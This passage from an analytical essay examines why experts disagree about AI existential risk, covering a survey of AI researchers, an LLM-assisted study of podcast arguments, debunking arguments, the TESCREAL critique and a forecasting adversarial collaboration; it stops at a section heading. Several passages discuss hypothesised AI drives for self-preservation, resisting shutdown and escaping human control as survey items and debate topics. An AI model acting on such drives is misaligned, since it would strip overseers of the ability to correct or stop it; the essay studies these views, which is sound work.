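The layers helped more with assumptions that the parties shared or left unstated. OpenAI, Burnham and the nonprofits all want humans in control, so someone who read only for agreement would have concluded that they wanted the same thing. Asking what each meant by control, and who would exercise it, shows how they differ. Similarly, a reader who checked only the perplexity figures would have had little reason to compare OpenAI's phrase "relative to people" with Pachocki's remark that the two kinds of intelligence are not comparable.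 The worldview layer gives a reason to look for that contradiction, though a careful reader could have found it without the method.

Including the AI ethics camp also shows that limits on frontier models would leave out facial-recognition software. In their 2023 essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defended excluding technology far below superintelligence, arguing that applying similar standards to it would water down the focus on more powerful systems.

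## Do experts differ over worldviews, forecasts or values?

Layered analysis found the worldviews behind the dispute over frontier AI in a few texts. Two larger studies allow a better test of whether people who seem to be arguing about facts really differ in worldview. One asked AI experts which statements they agreed with, and the other split hundreds of interviews into premises to find where opposing arguments first diverge.

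### Tool or agent

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. People with strong opinions about AI safety, for or against, may have been more likely to respond, so the survey's percentages are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

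The survey's nine statements came from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Field used a language model to pick out the most common objections to worrying about AI, then reworded them as claims that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

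| Statement | Agree, all experts | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
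| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

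Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work, and they wanted AGI sooner. Those who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". Controllability is also a theme of the review by Bareis and colleagues.

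The clusters are looser than their names suggest, and the experts didn't divide neatly between them. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also gave answers from both clusters. Since 43% said catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have said both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

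The contrast between safety researchers and everyone else depends on very few people. Every mean in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so about seven people must have answered. If one of the seven had switched from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the mean would have moved by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field carried out the survey. The two-point gap between safety researchers and industry on whether risks are overstated is too wide to be due to one respondent, but it could easily be narrower among safety researchers elsewhere.

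### Does a worldview explain the answers?

A worldview could explain why experts' answers correlate, but so could simpler explanations. For example, someone who believes that an off switch will always work has a good reason to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, whatever their deeper outlook.

A link between beliefs that have little logical connection would be better evidence for a worldview. The statement about AI welfare comes closest to testing this. If people who see AI as an agent shared a broader outlook on what kind of thing AI is, they might also be expected to take its welfare more seriously. Field found that answers to this statement barely correlated with answers to the others, though the seven or so safety researchers scored it a full point higher than the rest. A stronger test would give people evidence on one belief, such as new trials of an off switch, and see whether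 unrelated beliefs also changed.

Field's own explanation gives more weight to ignorance. Many respondents hardly knew the basic vocabulary of AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

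Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but worry about AI could equally lead people to read the research. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half the sample agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence", which describes the reasoning behind that prediction.

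The survey included an experiment that might have distinguished between these explanations. Respondents read one of four texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. Field takes this as a sign that respondents' worldviews are robust. But only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per text, too few to detect anything except a large difference between the texts. A few minutes' reading also does little to make up for a lack of knowledge.

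The answers appear to date from 2024, before AI agents did much research at OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the 42% who thought AGI was too distant to worry about may have changed their minds since. If they have, their opinion was at least partly a forecast, because it changed in response to evidence.

### Where opposing arguments diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong applied the method they had used on Yampolskiy's argument to the Lex Fridman podcast as a whole. The September 2026 version of their study covers 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately listed the premises behind each conclusion, including those the argument needed but the speaker left out. They labelled every premise with one of the five types, from current fact to evaluation. A third model compared the two lists and settled the differences.

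The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for conflicting premises. A "root" disagreement doesn't depend on any earlier disagreement, while a "derivative" one follows from another. Suppose two guests disagree about whether engineers can control a superintelligence, and also about whether governments should stop anyone from building it. If they disagree about stopping it only because they disagree about control, the disagreement about control is the root and the other is derivative. Settling the question of control might resolve both disagreements, whereas arguing about what governments should do would probably resolve neither.

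Koçak and colleagues found much less conflict in the debates about jobs and human relationships with AI than in the debate about existential risk. On existential risk, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs conflicted. Only 833 of 2,358 pairs on jobs, and 255 of 1,030 on relationships, produced disagreements that they could sort by type. For example, an optimist who says AI will spare people tedious tasks and a pessimist who says the profits will go to a few owners can both be right.

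| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current fact | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluation | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definition | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often guests used each type of premise. In the arguments about existential risk, 39% of premises were current facts, but only 19% of root disagreements were about facts. Forecasts made up 11% of premises and 26% of root disagreements. So the guests agreed about most of the facts they cited, but disagreed about what would cause what and what would happen next.

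The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would compete with people for resources and displace them. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten guests, was that progress remains narrow and gradual, with no credible route to superintelligence soon. One optimist compared self-improving AI to science, which also improves its own methods but, in that guest's view, uses exponentially more resources to keep producing results at a steady rate. This is a stronger claim about diminishing returns than the one in Cotra's model, and data on research budgets and output provide some evidence about it.

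Values had a larger role in the debate about relationships. Six guests argued that AI companions relieve loneliness, and five that they take the place of human partners. Both are causal claims, and each could be true of different people. Other guests disagreed about whether a bond with a machine that only simulates affection is a genuine relationship, which measuring loneliness could not settle. However, guests also invoked values more often in this debate. Evaluations made up 26% of their premises and 30% of their root disagreements, a difference of four percentage points (95% confidence interval −9 to +17), so it isn't clear that they were more likely to disagree about values than about other premises.

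The method makes disagreements about values less likely to count as roots. An evaluation is usually a claim that some state of affairs is good or bad, so a disagreement over it often depends on an earlier disagreement about whether that state will come about. Evaluations made up 16% of all the disagreements about existential risk, roughly their share of premises, but only 11% of the roots.

### How far to trust the percentages

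Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation, a good result for the first stage. For the later stages, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. On existential risk, the two working models found the same conflict 74% of the time, and 60% of the time they also placed it at the same point in the argument. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. This agreement shows that the procedure is fairly consistent, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

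The thousands of pairs also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. They come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and a single conclusion can appear in about a hundred pairs, so one eccentric guest could affect many results. Koçak and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. Causal claims were 11.5 percentage points more common among the roots than among the premises. Treating every pair as independent gives a range of 10.6 to 12.4 points, which is far too narrow. Resampling the conclusions widens it to between 6.4 and 16.9, so causal claims are still more common among the roots than chance would predict.

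The best check is the December 2025 version of the same study, which covered 1,130 conclusions. The table compares the two versions on existential risk.

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that truly conflicted | 1,072 of 1,118 | 7,526 of 9,182 |
| Root: causal claim | 37% | 40% |
| Root: forecast | 27% | 26% |
| Root: current fact | 19% | 19% |
| Root: definition | 17% | 4% |
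| Root: evaluation | 1% | 11% |

Causes and forecasts have the largest shares in both versions, and those shares are almost the same, so that finding looks solid. The shares for values and definitions look less reliable. In December, values were almost never the root of a disagreement and definitions often were, but nine months later the order had reversed. The guests are unlikely to have changed their minds that much, so the difference probably comes from the larger sample and the revised procedure. The 11% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how much values matter in disagreements about existential risk.

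The results on jobs also changed. Causal claims fell from 59% to 38% of roots, but the December figure was based on only seven optimistic and six pessimistic conclusions.

### Premise types or layers?

The five premise types are an alternative to the four layers for sorting a dispute. Layers rank statements by depth, whereas premise types group them by what could settle them. In earlier work, Koçak and Puranam suggested that people resolve differences over facts and causes by research, and differences over values by negotiation. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) argue that people can conflict even when their incentives agree, because they interpret the same information differently. They argue that resolving such a conflict should begin with a diagnosis. They also found that people consider differences over values harder to resolve than differences over causes.

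If that is right, the podcast results are evidence against starting with myths. People who disagree about whether an AI would resist shutdown could learn more from testing whether AIs do than from comparing stories about robots. Another advantage of the types is that researchers can measure how consistently people or models apply them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the layers.

Evidence can't always settle a causal disagreement, though. In the December version, Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal disputes about existential risk into 12 themes and considered what research could do for each. They judged that experiments or simulations could directly address a few, such as the effects of regulation. For others, including whether safeguards would work, research could only narrow the possibilities. They expected evidence to have little effect on the dispute over whether the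 danger comes from human misuse or from the nature of advanced AI. Even where research is possible, finding the right question doesn't guarantee agreement, as forecasters on opposite sides discovered in an adversarial collaboration.

The December version also found something like a difference in worldview beneath the causal disputes. Optimists tended to see AI as an artefact that people design, while pessimists tended to see its development as a process from which new and uncontrollable behaviour emerges. Koçak and colleagues concluded that the experts held "more fundamental, opposing worldviews". This is close to Field's division between tool and agent, although one study used ratings and the other interviews. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers grouped the themes by hand and already knew the public debate, where the same contrast is familiar.

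It would be sensible to combine the methods by sorting the premises first, then looking for a worldview where two people have seen the same evidence about a cause and still disagree. LeCun and Yampolskiy might be such a pair. In the December analysis, their root disagreement was that LeCun thinks engineers can control AI's behaviour through design, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models labelled both claims as current facts, but no one can look up whether either is true, since no superintelligence exists. The label means that the speakers stated their claims flatly, without giving a cause, so some of the 19% of disagreements over "facts" may be background beliefs that Inayatullah would put in the worldview layer.

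The five types also obscure metaphors. Yampolskiy's comparison of releasing advanced AI openly to distributing nuclear weapons was classified as another current fact. The sorting model gave 31 of the 21,524 disagreements labels of its own, such as "analogical" or "presupposition clash", and the researchers moved these into the standard types. One of them, between Sam Altman and the archaeologist Edwin Barnhart, became a causal disagreement about whether one concern crowds out others. These cases are too few to affect the percentages, but a model that has to choose among five types will seldom record that two people are thinking in different metaphors, however often it happens.

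### What the speakers left unsaid

The strongest reason to look for the assumptions behind speakers' arguments is that many go unstated. In the 2026 version, speakers left out 42.5% of evaluative premises and 39.7% of definitional ones. Anyone who examined only what the guests said would have missed these values and definitions, on which their conclusions depended.

Many of those values are too obvious to mention. The December version attributes five unstated evaluations to Yampolskiy, including that destroying humanity would be bad, a view LeCun presumably shares. An unstated premise matters to a dispute only if the other side would reject it. For example, a guest may assume that a small chance of extinction outweighs a large and likely benefit, and an opponent may assume the reverse.

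The proportion also depends heavily on the method. In December, Koçak and colleagues reported that speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated. The models infer these premises from what a speaker must believe for the conclusion to follow, and usually more than one set of premises would fit. Someone doing a layered analysis makes much the same kind of inference when assigning a worldview to a camp. Asking the guests whether they accept the premises attributed to them would be a useful check on either method.

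### Where the AI ethics camp went

For an early test of their method, Koçak and colleagues chose five podcast guests whose opinions on AI risk were known to vary widely: Andreessen, Amodei, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc. None belongs to the AI ethics camp. The podcast has hosted people who work on related subjects, such as the computer scientist Michael Kearns on algorithmic fairness and Kate Darling on the ethics of robots, but Gebru and Bender do not appear to have been guests. In the December version, about 88% of the speakers were men, and academics and technology executives together made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk.

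The topics that matter most to the ethics camp rarely came up. The 1,943 conclusions produced 3,215 topic assignments, because a conclusion could belong to several topics. Only 50 of these assignments were for bias and discrimination, and 57 were for surveillance and privacy. Neither topic was among the three debates in which Koçak and colleagues looked for root disagreements.

Sorting people into optimists and pessimists can also separate those who worry mainly about AI's present harms. Four guests argued that AI's real dangers are bias, fraud, inequality and similar harms, and that catastrophe from AGI is speculative or far off. The models classified them as optimists about existential risk, alongside guests who expect superintelligence to save humanity from climate change and nuclear war. But the models classified another guest, who complained that talk of an AI uprising hides present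 dangers, as a pessimist. An ethics scholar could therefore end up in either group, and the group averages would hide how her views differ from both.

Field's survey has the same gap. None of its nine statements mentions discrimination, working conditions or corporate power. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone with that opinion would probably agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so would appear to support the "controllable tool" view.

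The finding that causes and forecasts matter most therefore applies mainly to the argument between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't. DAIR's disagreement with both camps is partly about whose needs should come first and who may refuse a system, which are questions of value. To find out how much of that disagreement is about values, researchers would need to interview ethics scholars, safety researchers and accelerationists about the same proposal, such as a ban on police use of facial recognition. They could give everyone the same error rates and arrest figures, then ask what further evidence would change their answer. People who said that no evidence would change it are probably disagreeing about values.

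## Does exposing a worldview weaken the argument built on it?

Suppose interviews of this kind did uncover the worldview behind someone's answer. Many people would treat the discovery as a reason to reject the answer. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Against a member of the safety camp, it would go like this:

1. She believes that AI could cause human extinction because of her worldview.
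2. That worldview would have led her to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. A belief that someone would hold whether or not it was true is unjustified.
4. Her belief is therefore unjustified.

Showing that she has the worldview doesn't establish premise 1. She may have adopted the worldview because she already feared AI, or the same evidence may have led her to both. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it concerns what she would think if AI were safe. Geoffrey Hinton long expected AI more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023, he shortened his estimate because of what large language models could do, and he left Google to speak about the danger. Premise 2 is hard to defend when someone's opinion changes with the evidence, as his did.

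Premise 3 is too strong. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way, but his belief is still justified because bags rarely snag. Whether a belief is justified depends on how often people who form beliefs in that way turn out to be right. To debunk a belief about AI, a critic therefore has to show that the worldview behind it tends to mislead people on questions of this kind. A long record of failed predictions would help show this, unlike the worldview's name or history.

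### What a successful debunking removes

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. He could have had the same dream if benzene were not a ring, so the dream was not evidence for the ring. Chemists were still right to accept the structure, because it explained which compounds benzene forms, and X-rays later confirmed it. Rejecting it because it came from a dream would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, which is dismissing a claim because of its origin instead of testing whether it is true.

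A successful debunking shows that one person lacks a good reason for a belief. The belief may still be true, and other people may have better reasons for it. The debunking should affect other people's confidence only if they were relying on that person's word, just as a speaker's financial interests matter only for claims we take on trust. MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely is a judgement, so it matters what kind of people made it and how well such people usually judge. Readers can assess MIRI's argument about training methods by examining the methods themselves, without relying on MIRI's judgement.

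### Eugenics and the pursuit of general AI

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known genealogy of ideas about AI, which groups seven movements or beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists want humanity's descendants to settle space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can using evidence, and longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

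According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres connect all seven TESCREAL movements to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and trace it back to Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. They add that the movements share many members, promise both paradise and apocalypse, and are still obsessed with IQ. On DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the two conclude that discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. Other scholars still use this genealogy, as in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which argues that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalised people.

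Some of transhumanism's historical ties to eugenics are well established. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. *Against TESCREALISM* replies that using this history to discredit present-day views is the genetic fallacy, since by the same reasoning anyone with a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Statistics is a more awkward example for the ethics camp. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation and regression. Researchers now use these methods to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody would reject an audit because of Galton's link to eugenics.

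The charge is only partly fair to Gebru and Torres, because they mainly criticise a goal, building artificial general intelligence. The history of a goal can matter more than the history of a factual claim, since no experiment can settle which goals are worth pursuing. Someone who learns that her admiration for high IQ comes from a tradition that justified forced sterilisation may well ask whether she would admire it without that tradition's influence. But a researcher who wants general AI in order to cure diseases has a reason that does not depend on Galton's ideas. The claim about present attitudes also needs its own evidence, from what people in these movements say and how their systems treat different groups.

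The genealogy works less well against the fear of extinction. Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the bundle, yet Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone and Andreessen dismisses the danger. A worldview they share can't by itself have produced a fear that only one of them has. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about the danger while remaining a transhumanist. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became MIRI to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, which he later came to see as a mortal danger.

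Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks a longtermist who took this seriously would consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists campaign about AI instead because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Brennan goes too far in adding that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". People who have spent years imagining superhuman minds may find a forecast of one easier to believe, and that influence would be hard for them to notice.

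Some replies from the criticised movements concede more. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition* calls the equation of transhumanism with eugenics "farcical", but finds it more reasonable to worry that some plans for long-term safety could worsen inequality. *conspiracy theories left futurism and the attack on tescreal* accuses Gebru and Torres of sometimes making false or misleading statements. It also admits that the best theories for weighing the interests of future people seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases and, in real ones, levels of risk that the public would not accept. These are objections to what the theories imply, so they would be just as strong if transhumanism had no historical link to eugenics.

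### Truth, sincerity and rightness

Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) judged the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction by three standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that people who want to reach an understanding, rather than merely get their way, must say what is true, mean what they say, and respect norms that are right in the circumstances. Westerstrand and colleagues concluded that talk of existential risk falls short of all three standards.

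Only their discussion of truth bears directly on whether AI is dangerous. They argue that intelligence and consciousness belong to living people who share a world with others, and that people are confused when they attribute them to brains, let alone to machines that imitate brains. They infer that AI by itself can no more threaten humanity than any other object can. The inference fails even if they are right about minds, because a machine can pursue a harmful goal without understanding it.

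On sincerity, Westerstrand and colleagues note that Sam Altman warned of extinction while running a company whose mission was to build general AI, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI rules. They admit that they cannot know what anyone really thinks and that some people who give such warnings probably believe them. Their evidence is a reason to trust Altman's word less, but his warning could be true even if he didn't mean it.

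On rightness, Westerstrand and colleagues object that the argument relies on Western legal ideas and on longtermism, whose utilitarian foundations many people reject. But the fear of extinction doesn't require longtermism. As Brennan points out, people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100, so they fear for people alive now as well as for those not yet born. Rightness matters more in choosing a remedy. Westerstrand and colleagues mention the low-paid workers in Kenya who sorted data for ChatGPT. Those workers could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still object to a treaty nobody had consulted them about.

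### Luddites and communists

Andreessen dismisses critics of technology as Luddites or communists. His manifesto says the campaign against progress is based on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". This history is doubtful, because the precautionary principle, which he lists as part of the campaign, entered law through West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Helen Toner and Vitalik Buterin welcome competition and technology and also think AI could cause a catastrophe, so that conclusion doesn't depend on communist ideas.

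Calling a critic of AI a Luddite doesn't refute her argument. The English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 objected mainly to employers who used the machines to cut wages and evade the customs of their trades. They had a point, given how long wages then lagged behind output. A critic's resemblance to them doesn't settle whether she is right about wages now.

Andreessen would also fare badly if judged the same way. He paraphrases the Futurist manifesto of Filippo Marinetti, who helped write the manifesto of Italian Fascism in 1919. It would be silly to conclude from this that technology does not raise living standards. Finding a disreputable source for an idea proves little, because critics can find one for almost any idea.

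Debunking could still discredit a particular critic's testimony. Suppose a communist believes that every new machine makes workers poorer, and would believe it whatever the pay records showed. His prediction that AI will lower wages would then be no evidence that it will, but an economist would still have to check the pay records to find out whether the prediction was true.

### Turning the test on the method

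Causal layered analysis has a worldview of its own. Inayatullah acknowledges this in a note to his 1998 paper, where he describes it as committed to combining methods within a layered view of reality. If revealing the worldview behind an argument were enough to discredit it, the analysis would be discredited too. Anyone who still accepts the analysis after learning its worldview can't reject the arguments of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR just because they also rest on worldviews.

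Inayatullah can reply that he never set out to prove anyone wrong, since he treats the answers from causal layered analysis as neither right nor wrong and uses them to start a dialogue. Virmajoki gives this position some support in *The shining*, a 2026 study of the philosophy of futures studies, by arguing that researchers should judge a method by how well it serves its purpose, so the inability of causal layered analysis to predict anything is not an objection to it.

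Its purpose, however, is to show how deeper layers shape the way people think about the future, which requires factual claims about those people. Virmajoki therefore asks how researchers know that the layers they find structure anyone's thinking, how they infer a worldview from an interview, and what would count as evidence that a metaphor limits the futures a group can imagine. Inayatullah's paper gives examples of what workshop participants said, but it doesn't answer these questions.

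One danger is circular reasoning. *Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, a blog post, asks whether explanations at the layer of social causes are evidence for the worldview beneath them, or whether an analyst needs to have the worldview in place first. Suppose an analyst infers from Anthropic's support for safety laws that the company has a worldview centred on control, and then uses that worldview to explain the support. The support is then both the evidence for the worldview and the thing the worldview explains. A commercial motive would explain it equally well, so the analyst needs further evidence, such as how the company behaves when control would cost it money.

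Analysts can also classify the same person differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list Andreessen with Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among influential figures from the longtermist movement, and think Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev use him to represent a camp opposed to MIRI. In his manifesto, Andreessen treats "existential risk" as a slogan of his enemies, so the second description fits him better. The first may mean only that he has grand hopes for the distant future, but then it reveals little about which laws he wants.

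Neither study used causal layered analysis, but it would be easy to test how often two people who do use it agree. Researchers could give two analysts the same statements to sort into the four layers and report Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each analyst assigns 40% of the statements to the litany, 30% to social causes, 20% to worldview and 10% to myth, they would agree on 30% of the statements by chance (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If they agree on 65%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A high kappa would show that the sorting is consistent, but two analysts from the same camp could share a prejudice, so it would be better to recruit one from MIRI and one from DAIR.

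Inayatullah discourages debate about what belongs in which layer, so he would probably not welcome the experiment. When a workshop discussion doesn't fit the layers, he advises creating new categories with the participants. That is considerate towards them, but it also means a bad fit never counts against the method.

Evidence can refute a particular analysis more easily than it can refute the method. If a worldview produces a belief, people who hold the worldview should tend to hold the belief, and people who abandon the worldview should become less sure of the belief. New evidence should make little difference to those who keep the worldview. An analyst who writes down these predictions before interviewing anyone can be proved wrong, and deserves more credence if the predictions come true.

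Riedy, in *An Integral extension of causal layered analysis*, values the method but thinks its layers mix up different things. Riedy uses Integral Theory, a framework from the American writer Ken Wilber, which looks at individuals and groups, each from outside and from within. For climate change, it gives equal attention to emissions, energy systems, personal values and a society's shared ways of talking. Causal layered analysis instead treats worldviews and metaphors as deeper than data and systems. Riedy objects that this favours cultural explanations, and that an analysis of culture can be superficial too.

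The method is also little help in explaining what individuals do. Riedy gives the example of a powerful politician who blocks climate policy for reasons that have much to do with personal experience. This matters for AI because a few founders and executives make many of the most important decisions. An analyst who explained OpenAI's choices entirely by the worldview of Silicon Valley would miss any choices Altman made that another chief executive with the same outlook would not have made.

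Riedy adds that the method makes it hard to judge which worldview is preferable, and suggests ranking worldviews by how developed and inclusive they are. This ranking would settle little in the dispute over AI. Longtermists could claim to rank highest because they count everyone who will ever live, while *Whose Safety?* argues that their idea of humanity does not include everyone alive today.

The idea of development also gives analysts another way to debunk objections. Riedy suggests that some complaints about causal layered analysis may come from people who have not yet developed the capacity to step back from their own worldview. An analyst who relied on this explanation could dismiss any objection by calling the person who raised it immature. Virmajoki asks other Integral writers who make similar claims how anyone identifies the stages of development. If someone at too low a stage uses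 a method and gets useful results, Virmajoki also asks, are the results invalid, or is the theory of stages mistaken?

### What to do with an exposed worldview

Exposing a worldview does more good when it gives people something specific to argue about. Brennan dislikes how Torres uses the TESCREAL label, but thinks it can help outsiders see what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both take for granted. They assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to other stars. A reader who followed only their quarrel might never notice these premises. Once the premises are stated, people can dispute each one separately and check which conclusions depend on it. The case for a halt, for instance, doesn't depend on wanting to settle other stars, since someone who wants humanity to stay on Earth has just as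 much reason to avoid extinction.

A worldview can also make people ask too narrow a question. Asking how to make general AI safe assumes that somebody will build it. Gebru and Torres recommend building well-defined systems for particular purposes instead. As Jaiswal reports, they argue that nobody can design appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on any connection to Galton's eugenics, and safety researchers who doubt that present tests can rule out misalignment might accept much of it. Developers can answer that they test general systems on the most dangerous tasks first, but those tests do not cover uses that nobody has thought of.

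*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes the concept of AI safety, a general aim that most people could accept, from particular conceptions of it. The ideas that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception, which takes a definite view of general AI's place in human history and whether it is desirable. Critics can reject that conception and propose a better one without condemning safety researchers who don't hold it.

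Exposing a worldview is most useful for finding premises that need their own support. Bareis and colleagues looked for unargued assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, collected in September 2024. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They found that many authors assumed without argument that machines would become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that AI depends on. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that the growth of AI's abilities would run into physical limits and falling research productivity.

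These gaps are more serious for some arguments than for others. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on a claim about consciousness, so it can set that gap aside. But it has to address Thorstad's objection, because its forecast of rapid superintelligence assumes that AI research will overcome the limits he describes. Researchers can test that assumption whatever they think of transhumanism.

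## Has making worldviews explicit brought opponents closer?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people with opposed views on the danger of AI to argue for eight weeks. This was the most thorough test of whether people agree more after explaining their assumptions to each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the exercise an adversarial collaboration, meaning joint research in which opponents agree on methods and look for what would change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

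### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were "sceptics", who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were safety researchers and others who knew AI well. FRI found many of them through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also paid for the study.

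The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

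| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The drop from 25% to 20% makes the debate look more effective than it probably was. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so nobody can say how much of the drop the discussion caused.

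Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants said the sceptics' best arguments were that killing everybody is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave much the same list, and they were about as good at listing the concerned group's arguments. Listing arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding, though. In a stricter one, which the economist Bryan Caplan named the ideological Turing test, people argue for a view they reject while judges try to tell them from its real supporters. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

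### What a crux is worth

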